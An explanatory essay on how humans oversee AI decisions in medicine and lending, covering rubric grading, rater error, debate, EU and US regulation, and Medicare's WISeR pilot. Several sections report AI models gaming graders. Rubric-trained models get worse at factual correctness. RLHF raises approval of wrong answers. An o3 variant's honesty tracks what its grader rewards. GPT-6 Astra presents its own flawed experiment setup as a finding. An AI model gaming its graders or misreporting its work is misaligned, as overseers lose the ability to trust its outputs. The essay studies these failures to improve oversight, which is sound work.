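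Models can write rubrics too. In *FinAutoRubric* (2026), three analysts compared machine-written rubrics with expert ones without being told which was which. On the 18 questions where the machine's rubric was longer, the analysts preferred it in 39 of 54 judgements. Longer rubrics may well catch more faults, but people also tend to mistake length for thoroughness, and preferring a rubric doesn't show that using it makes grading more accurate.

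### What disagreement between raters can mean

Two doctors may grade the same answer differently because one of them made a mistake. They may also have different priorities, for example if one accepts more risk to spare patients unnecessary tests. Or neither may be able to answer the question, because the case leaves out something important or because nobody knows the answer.

Borgohain and Mariathas tried to separate these causes. They found that consistent differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation, while about 82% depended on the particular combination of case, answer and physician. Some of that 82% is probably noise. In a study they cite, pathologists who looked twice at the same borderline breast biopsies agreed with their own first reading only 53% of the time. But no HealthBench physician graded the same case twice, so the amount of noise is unknown.

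*Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) found that ratings were fairly consistent on narrow questions, such as whether the AI had checked for warning signs. They were much less consistent on whether it had explained things clearly or addressed the patient's concerns, where differences in taste or values are easier to see.

Missing information also makes physicians disagree more. In HealthBench cases where more context or a clearer question would have helped, they disagreed 28% of the time, compared with 13.2% in cases with no uncertainty. Where the medicine itself was uncertain, they disagreed 13.4% of the time, hardly more than in the clear cases.

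That last result is surprising. It may arise because the criteria for such cases cover whether the answer mentions the uncertainty, which doctors can agree on without knowing the right treatment. Whatever the reason, the result means that agreement between doctors is poor evidence that they know the right answer. These categories also explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

To choose a remedy, a developer would need to know why the raters disagree. More raters help with noise, and a fuller case history helps with missing information. If raters want different things, somebody has to decide whose preferences the model should follow. If the question is too hard for all of them, they may not disagree, and then the developer won't notice the problem.

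### Why more raters don't remove a shared mistake

Suppose raters grade 1,000 outputs as right or wrong. On 50 of them, every rater makes the same mistake, perhaps because they all learned the same outdated guideline. On the other 950, each rater has an independent 20% chance of grading incorrectly. The developer uses a majority vote to decide each grade.

| Raters per output | Wrong labels from slips | Wrong labels from the shared mistake | Total |
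|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 190 | 50 | 240 |
| 3 | 99 | 50 | 149 |
| 5 | 55 | 50 | 105 |
| 11 | 11 | 50 | 61 |

Going from one rater to 11 removes nearly all the random errors by individual raters, but none of the mistakes they share. It also makes the shared mistakes look more trustworthy, because all 11 raters agree on them.

Raters' random slips mostly cancel out over many ratings, so a model trained on them will still tend to learn the right answer. Mistakes that the raters share don't cancel out, so the model will tend to learn those too. The developer could correct a shared mistake only by bringing in raters who learned something different or by using evidence that doesn't come from raters, such as clinical trial results.

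### Errors that a rubric doesn't list

Rubrics can leave out things their writers know. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested this by planting a single error in each of many medical answers and scoring the original and altered versions with the same rubric. In one example, the error multiplied a dose by 100, and the two versions got indistinguishable scores.

Twelve doctors, medical students and other health professionals reviewed a sample of the planted errors. In 80% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. Yet the most common result across three medical benchmarks was a tie.

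Farrow and colleagues also calculated how often the rubric scored the original above the damaged version, counting each tie as half. The result was 60% for HealthBench, where chance would give 50%. HealthBench Professional did little better than chance, probably because it has only about two criteria per question, compared with about 11 in HealthBench.

Wrong doses and wrong thresholds were among the errors that rubrics missed most often, although the clinicians all agreed that these errors mattered. Doctors write a rubric before seeing the answer, and they can't list every wrong number it might contain. An answer with the wrong dose still meets a criterion such as "recommends paracetamol".

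These errors were planted, and some of the original answers may have contained other errors. The result still matters for training, because training does not discourage mistakes that lose no points. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a small model on medical rubrics and had another model compare its answers with those it gave before training. The trained model kept winning on completeness but lost more often than it won on factual correctness, relevance and safety. The losses were steeper when a weaker grader scored answers against the rubric during training.

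### Learning to please the grader

Training directly on human approval can have the same effect on human raters. Wen and colleagues used RLHF to train small language models to answer questions about a long passage and to write short programs. They then paid people to judge whether each output was correct, with a bonus for accurate judgements. The raters had three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

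Training the model raised raters' approval of its outputs by 6 to 14 percentage points, but hardly made the outputs more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose from 41% to 65% when the reward model had learned from ratings of similar question-answering work. For programs, the share of wrong outputs they accepted rose by 18 percentage points.

Nobody designed the training to mislead people, but it rewarded answers that sounded right as much as answers that were right. Sounding right was probably easier for these small models to learn. Stronger models might have found more correct answers instead. The raters were also in a hurry and were not experts in the passages, although a doctor grading hundreds of answers may not have much more than three minutes for each.

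Larger models can learn a more general skill, working out what the grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured this at several points during the training of a version of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. They trained one copy of the model on documents in which its grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and another copy on documents in which the reverse was true. They then gave each copy a task it could finish only by breaking a promise.

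| Point in training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Late in training, the model's honesty depended almost entirely on what it predicted the grader would reward. The documents were false, the tasks involved coding, and the public never used this version of o3, so the figures are weak evidence of how a finished medical model would behave. But they show why a good grade can be ambiguous, since the model at that stage would have looked very honest if it had been tested only by a grader that rewarded honesty.

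The same ambiguity could arise in medicine. Suppose a rubric gives points for advising patients to see a doctor. A model that has learned to serve the patient's interests and one that has learned only to earn points will give the same advice, and raters will see the difference only in cases where the advice that earns points is not in the patient's interests.

### When checking is easier than producing

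People can sometimes check work they could never have done themselves. A mathematical proof may take years to find, but once someone has written it in a formal language, a proof checker such as Lean can confirm that every step follows from the ones before. A person must still check that the formal statement is the one they wanted to prove.

Some medical outputs are easier to check than to produce. A doctor can check a child's dose by looking up the recommended amount per kilogram and multiplying it by the child's weight. That takes about a minute, even if the model needed great skill to choose the drug.

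To judge a ten-year plan for managing someone's diabetes and kidney disease, a doctor has to predict how the patient would do under that plan and under the alternatives, which is most of the work of writing a plan. The doctor can check the individual doses and still have little idea whether the plan is the best one.

A loan officer reading a credit model's explanation can confirm that the applicant's income is correct. But the officer can't tell from the explanation whether the model gave income the right weight, or whether that weight will still be right in a recession.

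The final test of a medical or lending decision is what happens to the patient or the loan, which may take years to find out. Lenders can train a credit model on past repayments instead of people's opinions. That keeps a loan officer's mistaken beliefs out of the training data, except where those beliefs affected who got a loan. No similar record exists for most medical advice, so developers rely on human raters.

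A good test is also useful only if raters have time to run it. In the programming task, each problem had an average of 34 tests that determined whether a program worked. The raters could write and run their own tests, but wrote only two or three simple ones per program.

### Helping raters see more

If raters can't judge an output unaided, an AI might point out what they have missed. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to critique computer code. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The model also reported bugs that didn't exist, though people working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone.

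Another idea is debate, in which two AI models argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. The person may spot a flaw in an argument more easily when an opponent points it out. In 2024 Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong models helped weaker judges answer questions about a text that only the debaters could read. Kenton and colleagues, also in 2024, found debate less reliable when the debaters had no such private information.

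*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on ten scientific and technical topics that most people know little about. Some participants chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Others questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong statement half the time.

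| Arrangement | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One person, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One person, with a single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A group, after a debate, with weighted voting | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate clearly helped and a single adviser didn't. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar pattern with claims about COVID-19, where debate raised people's accuracy by 6.9% and a single adviser slightly lowered it. The single-adviser result is discouraging for hospitals, because a doctor who reads one model's recommendation and reasons is in much the same position. However, a good medical model is right far more than half the time.

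People who had read a debate answered 57.6% of the questions correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between the two options. Carro and colleagues had made the task harder by arranging for about half the participants to start with a mistaken view of the topic, but few hospitals would rely on a check with that level of accuracy.

Debates helped AI judges less consistently. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall could be due to chance. Both were still far more accurate than the people, so a developer who only wanted correct labels might choose them over human raters.

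Some evidence suggests that debate can improve training too. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues in which models trained through debate gamed their reward less than models trained on ordinary AI feedback. In another 2026 study, by Wells and colleagues, debate training made models more accurate at mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Debate may also become less effective as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of several oversight methods in which all succeeded less often as the gap in ability between the overseer and the model grew, though debate did best.

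A third way to help raters is to break a long answer into small claims and check each one. Farrow and colleagues tried this on 380 pairs of medical answers in which the rubric had missed the planted error. An AI split each answer into claims, searched for evidence and flagged any claim it couldn't support. It flagged about 78% of the planted errors, including many of the wrong doses. But it also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers.

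Nobody checked whether those extra flags were real errors. If most were false alarms, a doctor would waste a lot of time on them and might start ignoring them. If most were real, the original answers were much worse than their scores suggested. Splitting an answer up also works better for some faults than for others. It can miss that a treatment plan is wrong for the patient when every claim in the plan is true.

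### Faults that experts still find

Experts who take their time can still find many faults in the best models' work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave models some of its regular work, such as planning experiments and designing charts, and had people grade the results by the standards it applies to staff. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

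One of the faults would have been easy to miss for someone reading only the conclusion. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their word limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (November 2026) reported that none of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met Epoch's standard for its employees. Even the two models that top Epoch's index of benchmark results fell short, so a leading benchmark score doesn't mean a careful grader would accept the work.

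Epoch's staff were grading tasks that they still do better than the models, so they knew what good work looked like. They had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Once a model is better than its graders at a task, they may find no faults either because the work is excellent or because its only faults are ones they would have made themselves.

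## Whether accountability needs a person behind each decision

A reviewer might be worth having even if they correct no errors. Someone whose bank refuses them a loan, or whose insurer won't pay for an operation, will want to know why. They will want somebody to reconsider if the reasons are wrong, and may want compensation if the mistake has harmed them.

Accountability does not obviously require a person to approve the original decision. A bank can explain why its model refused an application, have an employee hear the complaint, and pay damages as a company. Whether someone must also review each case beforehand depends partly on the law and partly on what reviewers actually do when the law requires them.

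### European law

People often describe Article 14 of the EU's AI Act as requiring a human in the loop, but it is looser than that. The developer of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate for the system, those people must be able to:

- understand its abilities and limits well enough to notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of their own tendency towards automation bias;
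- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular case;
- stop it safely.

A bank could satisfy this with a human on the loop, who watches the model and steps in when needed. Article 14 requires people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it in only one case, remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Article 26 also requires the organisation using a high-risk system to give its overseers the training, authority and support they need.

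The high-risk uses include assessing a person's creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance for individuals, deciding who qualifies for public healthcare, and triaging emergency patients. Diagnostic software usually counts as high-risk too, but because it is a medical device that needs outside certification.

None of these duties applies yet. The duties for listed uses such as credit scoring were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. The law came into force six days before that date, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The duties now start on 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The same law postponed the duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

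Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. A lender can decide automatically if this is necessary for a contract or the customer has explicitly consented, but the customer can then give their side, contest the decision and demand that a person intervene. National law can also authorise automated decisions, with its own safeguards.

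Lenders might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee pass on the model's decision. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave them a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the bank would owe the applicant an explanation it couldn't give, and the agency, which knew how the score worked, would owe them nothing.

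The ruling suggests that European courts will look at who or what determined the result, regardless of who signed it. A loan officer's involvement counts for little under Article 22 if the officer refuses nearly everyone with a low score, just as a reviewer who approves everything makes no difference in the error formula.

### American rules on medical software and credit

American law regulates some software less if doctors can check its recommendations. Under a 2016 statute, software isn't a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as an ECG, it must work from medical information, and it must advise a health professional. The professional must also be able to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

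The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. It expects developers to describe in plain language what data the software uses, how it reaches its recommendations and how well it performed in testing. The FDA also relaxed its preference for software that offers a list of options. It now doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

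So software that reads an X-ray is a device even if it gives clear reasons for its output, while software that recommends an antibiotic from a patient's notes may not be. The second rule relies on doctors using the reasons they can see to catch mistakes. The doctors in Pakistan who received flawed advice from GPT-4o could read its reasoning, and many still followed the advice. A developer can meet the FDA's condition without measuring how often doctors catch mistakes.

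American law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, but it doesn't require a person to review the application. Under Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days to tell an applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give the main reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. The reasons must be specific, so it isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The regulation doesn't give applicants a right to have a person reconsider their application.

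A loan rejection letter whose reasons come from a model can still help a borrower. If the letter gives "missed payments in the past year" as the reason and there were none, the borrower can get the record corrected and apply again. A loan officer's signature would add little, since the officer would probably have taken the reasons from the same model.

### What banking supervisors expect

American supervisors have recently moved away from detailed rules on banks' models. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) replaced the guidance that had applied since 2011. The Federal Reserve issued it with two other agencies, including the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

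SR 26-2 is guidance, mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, on how to develop, validate, monitor and govern their models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin on the guidance, states that the guidance isn't enforceable and that supervisors won't criticise a bank for failing to comply. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Regulation B applies to both a conventional credit-scoring model and a language model that reads an applicant's bank statements and recommends a refusal, but SR 26-2 covers only the first, even though the second's errors may be harder to find.

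The agencies said they would ask the public for information about banks' use of AI. Meanwhile, Harker (2026) argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already had some of the tools they needed.

In November, the OCC gave its examiners a framework for banks' use of AI. Its title, *Super Intelligence* (2026), is the US government's new term for AI. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework covers credit decisions, payments and fraud detection, among other uses. A bank may classify the risk of each use by its possible consequences, how much agency the bank gives the AI, and how closely people oversee it. The framework creates no new expectations for banks.

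Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected that the OCC's framework ignores fair-lending risks when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026). Regulation B already requires lenders to give reasons, but applicants can't easily tell whether the stated reasons determined the decision. An examiner can check this, but is less likely to if the framework doesn't mention it.

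Singapore's approach places more emphasis on senior people. Under guidelines that the Monetary Authority of Singapore published for consultation in November 2025, a financial firm would keep an inventory of its AI and grade each use by its impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it. Riskier uses would need stronger controls, including human oversight, and the board and senior managers would be accountable for the whole arrangement. Like the Financial Stability Board's practices, the guidelines would let a firm approve most loans without a person deciding each one.

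### Medicare's promise of a human reviewer

American health insurance is a good test of formal sign-off because a large public programme now promises that a clinician will review every denial. Medicare insures people aged 65 and over and some people with disabilities. Its traditional version rarely required doctors to get approval before treating patients. In January 2026, it began a pilot called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot covers about a dozen services that Medicare considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections in the spine. Doctors can request approval in advance or have their claims reviewed before Medicare pays.

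Six technology companies use AI to carry out the reviews. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, lets the software approve requests by itself, but "a human clinician with relevant clinical expertise" must review every refusal. CMS also audits the companies' decisions, according to its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like and discuss it with another clinician.

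The head of Humata Health, the company responsible for Oklahoma, told KFF Health News that the software immediately approves 88% of requests with adequate clinical support. But in KFF Health News' *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (2026), doctors described refusals that a careful reader should have caught. A radiologist had recorded four times that a patient had no numbness, but the refusal still cited numbness. An Arizona doctor requested a neck injection and got a refusal about the middle of the back.

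The doctors suspect that AI invented these details, but Humata's chief executive hadn't heard of any such errors. A tired clinician could also have made them. Either way, a clinician's review didn't stop them, though a few examples can't show how often this happens.

Data from Texas provide some evidence that the reviewers don't just rubber-stamp the software's decisions. Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* reports, citing *The Washington Post*, that about 62% of requests there got initial approval, rising to 84% after a physician's review. Physicians therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that weren't approved at first, or 58%. If the software alone had made the final decision, many more patients would have been refused. However, the figures cover a short period in one state, and some doctors may have sent better evidence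 before the physician's review. The figures also don't show whether the remaining refusals were correct.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained more official information by suing for it. The first records showed that two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in three months. One of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. Another company, Innovaccer, told CMS that its software wasn't ready and that it would have to approve everything at first.

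Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that a second set of records contained letters in which CMS challenged four of the six companies. In New Jersey, 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, and in Arizona the company had sent none. CMS also told Virtix that it had received complaints about blank or incomplete letters, and questioned the company's pattern of refusals. The companies that replied mostly blamed the rushed launch. The letters don't establish that anyone missed necessary care.

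A missing or blank letter undermines accountability even if a clinician reviewed the case properly, because the patient's doctor can't tell what to correct. The problem is worse because Medicare's existing appeals process, according to an official description of the pilot reproduced by congress.wiki (2026), applies to denied claims. A patient whose advance request fails must therefore have the treatment, and risk having to pay for it, before anyone can appeal. Patients who can't take that risk depend on their doctor to resubmit the request.

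### Who pays the reviewer

The companies that employ WISeR's reviewers earn a share of the money Medicare saves when they refuse a request. Under CMS's *WISeR Payment Methodology*, they earn nothing for a refusal that is later overturned. CMS also cuts payments to companies with poor quality scores, but only by 5% to 10%, according to the records EFF obtained.

Suppose a company correctly refuses 800 requests and earns $100 for each. If it also refuses 200 requests that Medicare should cover, and nobody gets them overturned, it earns $100,000, or $90,000 after a 10% penalty. A company that made only the correct refusals would earn $80,000. Doctors would have to overturn at least 112 of the 200 wrong refusals, or 56%, for the careless company to earn less than the careful one after the penalty.

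The $100 fee is invented, and the example leaves out the cost of handling resubmissions and CMS's power to expel inaccurate companies. It still shows why a clinician's licence isn't enough to make review independent. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, concluded that the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some claims to the companies.

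The pilot has changed how much treatment people get. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises a study by Neprash and Barnett in *JAMA*. Spinal steroid injections fell by 7% in the pilot states and rose by 14% elsewhere. Other targeted services fell by 22% in the pilot states and by 4% elsewhere. Use of services that Medicare had planned to include but left out didn't change significantly, so the pilot probably caused most of the difference. The effect faded in the second quarter, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the treatments patients didn't get would have been wasteful.

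### Signing in 1.2 seconds

The best-known example of empty sign-off comes from Cigna, a private American insurer. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months using a system called PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Economy for Everyone's *AI and Claims & Eligibility Systems* also cites the 1.2-second figure. At that speed, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours of doctors' time, whereas two minutes on each file would take 10,000 hours.

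Cigna disputed the report, saying that PxDx was a simple tool for matching treatments to diagnoses, not AI, and that it reviewed claims only after patients had been treated. Those are fair distinctions, but the case still shows that a rule requiring a doctor's signature doesn't ensure that a doctor considers the claim.

Several states have since passed laws that leave refusals of care to clinicians. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a doctor or another qualified health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Texas has barred automated systems from making such refusals, even in part. Arizona's law, which took effect in mid-2026, requires a medical director to review each refusal individually, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

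Like the WISeR rule, these laws let software approve treatment on its own and require a person only for refusals. This makes sense if wrongly refusing treatment is worse than wrongly paying for it. It also leaves people with fewer requests to review, since most are approved.

Arizona's wording comes closest to prohibiting a 1.2-second review, but to enforce it, a regulator would need records of how long reviewers spent and what they read. State insurance laws generally don't cover traditional Medicare or employers that insure their own staff. For WISeR, Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington asked that a human reviewer write an explanation for each refusal, according to the Miami Herald. Unless reviewers used AI to write them, these explanations would at least be evidence that someone had thought about the case.

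### How a human check can protect the wrong party

Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government, thinks rules that require human oversight can do harm even when everyone follows them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and found that most relied on people to do things that research suggests they can't do reliably, such as spotting an algorithm's errors. Green argues that these policies make flawed algorithms seem acceptable, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing to the human reviewer without having to justify using the algorithm at all.

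Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm suits the decision and to provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would review this justification before the agency could use the algorithm. For WISeR, this would have meant measuring before the launch how many wrong refusals clinicians catch, rather than collecting complaints afterwards.

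Green's argument explains why "a clinician reviews every denial" isn't an adequate answer to someone who asks whether the denials are right. It doesn't imply that software should refuse claims alone, which might have been worse for patients in Texas, judging by how many requests physicians went on to approve.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish warns that the person nearest to an automated system, such as a human reviewer, can take the blame for its failures, which protects the system and the company that made it. She compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

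One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control. They made serious mistakes, but because of automation they had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and they had to take over just when the speed readings had become unreliable.

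When a doctor must sign hundreds of AI-written reports a day, the signature can make a rare error look like a personal failure, even if almost nobody would have caught it at that pace. The hospital that set the pace and the developer that built the model may then have less reason to change anything. The American Medical Association's request for protection from liability is partly a response to this worry.

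### What a named person can change

Supporters of human responsibility can accept both arguments but reply that they apply only to people without real power. A clinician who can reverse a refusal, has time to read the file and loses nothing by approving the treatment is in a different position from one who signs refusals in batches. If that clinician's name is on the decision, the patient's doctor knows whom to call, and the clinician has a reason to get it right.

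Incentives affect how people review decisions, though not always for the better. When the Chinese small-business lender tied officers' evaluations to defaults, their favouritism did less damage but their aversion to the algorithm did more. A clinician who could be sued only for wrong refusals would probably approve almost everything.

The person held accountable doesn't have to be the one who handles each case. Since 2016, British regulators have been able to penalise a named senior manager at a bank for failings in that manager's area if the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent them. A manager responsible for automated lending may never see an application, but can change the model, slow its use or hire more people to hear complaints, none of which a junior loan officer can do. The manager is therefore the more useful person to hold responsible for a fault that affects thousands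 of borrowers.

Parsons and Rodman would want more than this in medicine, since they think the person who answers for a treatment should also have reasoned about it. This is reasonable when a patient and doctor are weighing the risks of surgery. It is less convincing for an insulin adjustment or a repeat prescription, where a patient harmed by a mistake might prefer to hold a well-insured company accountable rather than a doctor who barely reviewed the decision.

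Compensation doesn't depend on a reviewer either. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so a patient injured by defective diagnostic software will be able to claim against its maker without proving negligence. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss. Someone who lost a house purchase because a model wrongly rejected their mortgage application would need to claim against the lender under some other law.

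### Review on request

Giving people the right to ask for a human review costs much less than having a person review every case. Suppose 500 of 10,000 loan refusals are wrong, and 30% of the people wrongly refused ask for a review, compared with 5% of those correctly refused. As in the first section, the reviewer catches half of the errors and wrongly reverses 2% of the correct decisions.

| | Reviews | Wrong refusals corrected | Correct refusals reversed |
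|---|---|---|---|
| Every refusal | 10,000 | 250 | 190 |
| Only on request | 625 | 75 | about 10 |

Review on request takes about 8 reviews to correct one wrong refusal, while reviewing everything takes 40. Review on request also reverses far fewer correct refusals, because wrong refusals make up 24% of the cases the reviewer sees instead of 5%. The reviewer might do better in practice, since applicants can bring new information, such as proof that a debt belonged to someone else.

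But 350 of the 500 people wrongly refused never ask for a review, and the reviewer fails to correct the refusals of another 75. In health insurance, the share who never ask may be even larger. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that insurers refused at least one in eight standard requests across three American markets in 2025. Economy for Everyone cites figures for private Medicare plans in which patients or their doctors appealed only 11.5% of refusals and won 80.7% of those appeals.

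At those rates, 1,000 refusals lead to 115 appeals and 93 reversals, and nobody challenges the other 885. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, so the unchallenged refusals are probably wrong less often than the appealed ones. But if a fifth of them were wrong, 177 patients would have been wrongly refused, nearly twice as many as the appeals helped. The high success rate is good evidence that appeals are worth having and that the insurers' first decisions, whoever made them, were often poor or based on incomplete records.

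Whether a person needs to be behind each decision depends on how much harm a delay would cause. A borrower who gets clear reasons can usually wait two weeks for a person to reconsider, so a right to review on request gives substantial protection in lending. But a patient with a painful spinal fracture may suffer throughout those two weeks. In cases like that, a clinician should review the request before the insurer refuses it, as promised under WISeR, and the insurer should have to show how often the clinician changes the decision.

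## What a human check needs in order to work

A clinician who is required to review every refusal may still lack the time to read the file or the freedom to disagree. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* describes a commentary that sets four conditions clinicians need to meet for their judgement to protect patients: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical way to intervene. The EDPS has a similar list but adds that the reviewer must want to prevent harm, which depends partly on what the employer rewards.

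### What the reviewer needs

A reviewer can correct a model's error only by having information the model lacks or by interpreting the same facts better. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) tested language models on 500 medical questions and found that their confidence stayed high as useful clinical information was removed and their accuracy fell. So a doctor who knows that a patient stopped taking a drug last week can't rely on the model to show that this information is missing, because its output may give no sign of it. Nor does an explanation from the model make up for missing information. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians made worse antidepressant choices when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation.

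*Flow-by-Flow* expresses the time requirement as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of outputs, *L* the minutes a proper review takes and *C* the minutes reviewers have. Four reviewers who can each concentrate for six hours a day have 1,440 minutes between them. If the model produces 1,000 outputs a day, each gets about 86 seconds. If a proper review takes three minutes, the team can properly review only 480 of them.

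Evidence from patent offices suggests that people check less thoroughly when they have less time. Examiners whose promotion leaves them fewer hours per application search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less valid on average. Attention also fades within a shift. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, cites a study in which airport baggage screeners with a high workload began to miss more prohibited items after ten minutes.

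A person's own skill still matters when a model is helping. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the same people with and without AI on five tasks, and those who did better alone also did better with advice. The evidence that AI use causes lasting deskilling is weak so far, but having doctors read some cases without AI would keep them in practice and let the hospital measure how well they do without it. The EDPS cites research in which people who had seen a system fail during their training were less prone to automation bias.

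Overseers can have the authority to overrule an algorithm under the rules but not in practice. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could officially change the result, but some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from above. European law will require organisations to give overseers real authority, but to check that they have it, a regulator would have to look at what managers tell their staff.

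Overruling the model can also be more work and riskier for the reviewer than agreeing with it. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) gives the example of an endocrinologist who thinks a thyroid lump is a harmless cyst when an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. To overrule the tool, the doctor must document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy, and may be liable if the tool was right. Agreeing is safer for the doctor, but the patient then has a biopsy they probably don't need. A hospital could make the two choices more equal by asking for a written reason either way.

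Employers' goals influence reviewers even without explicit penalties. The European Data Protection Supervisor describes a European Commission study of 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. The professionals were no more likely to follow an AI system designed to reduce bias than one that wasn't, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

### One day's decisions

The first section's example of a model with a 1% error rate can also show how to use reviewers' time. Suppose, using illustrative figures, that the model makes 1,000 decisions a day and the same reviewers, who catch 50% of errors and wrongly override 2% of correct decisions, spend three minutes on each decision. Reviewing a day's decisions takes them 50 hours in total and, as before, raises the number of errors from 10 to about 25.

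Now suppose the model can flag its 200 least certain decisions, and these include 7 of the 10 errors. Reviewers check only those decisions, spending ten minutes on each. With the extra time, they catch 80% of the errors in this group and wrongly override 1% of the correct decisions. The table compares this with no review and with two ways it could go wrong.

| Arrangement | Hours | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors left |
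|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| All 1,000, three minutes each | 50 | 5 | 19.8 | about 25 |
| The 200 least certain, ten minutes each | 33 | 5.6 | 1.9 | about 6 |
| 200 at random, ten minutes each | 33 | 1.6 | 2.0 | about 10 |
| The 200 least certain, but the extra time doesn't help | 33 | 3.5 | 3.9 | about 10 |

The fourth row assumes that the model's uncertainty is unrelated to its errors. The 200 selected cases then contain only two errors, and 33 hours of careful review do not reduce the total number of errors. With these reviewers, the selected cases must contain at least three errors for the check to reduce the total. In the last row, the model selects the right cases but reviewers do no better than when they were rushing, so the total again does not fall. This is a real risk, because a case that is hard for the model may also be hard for a doctor.

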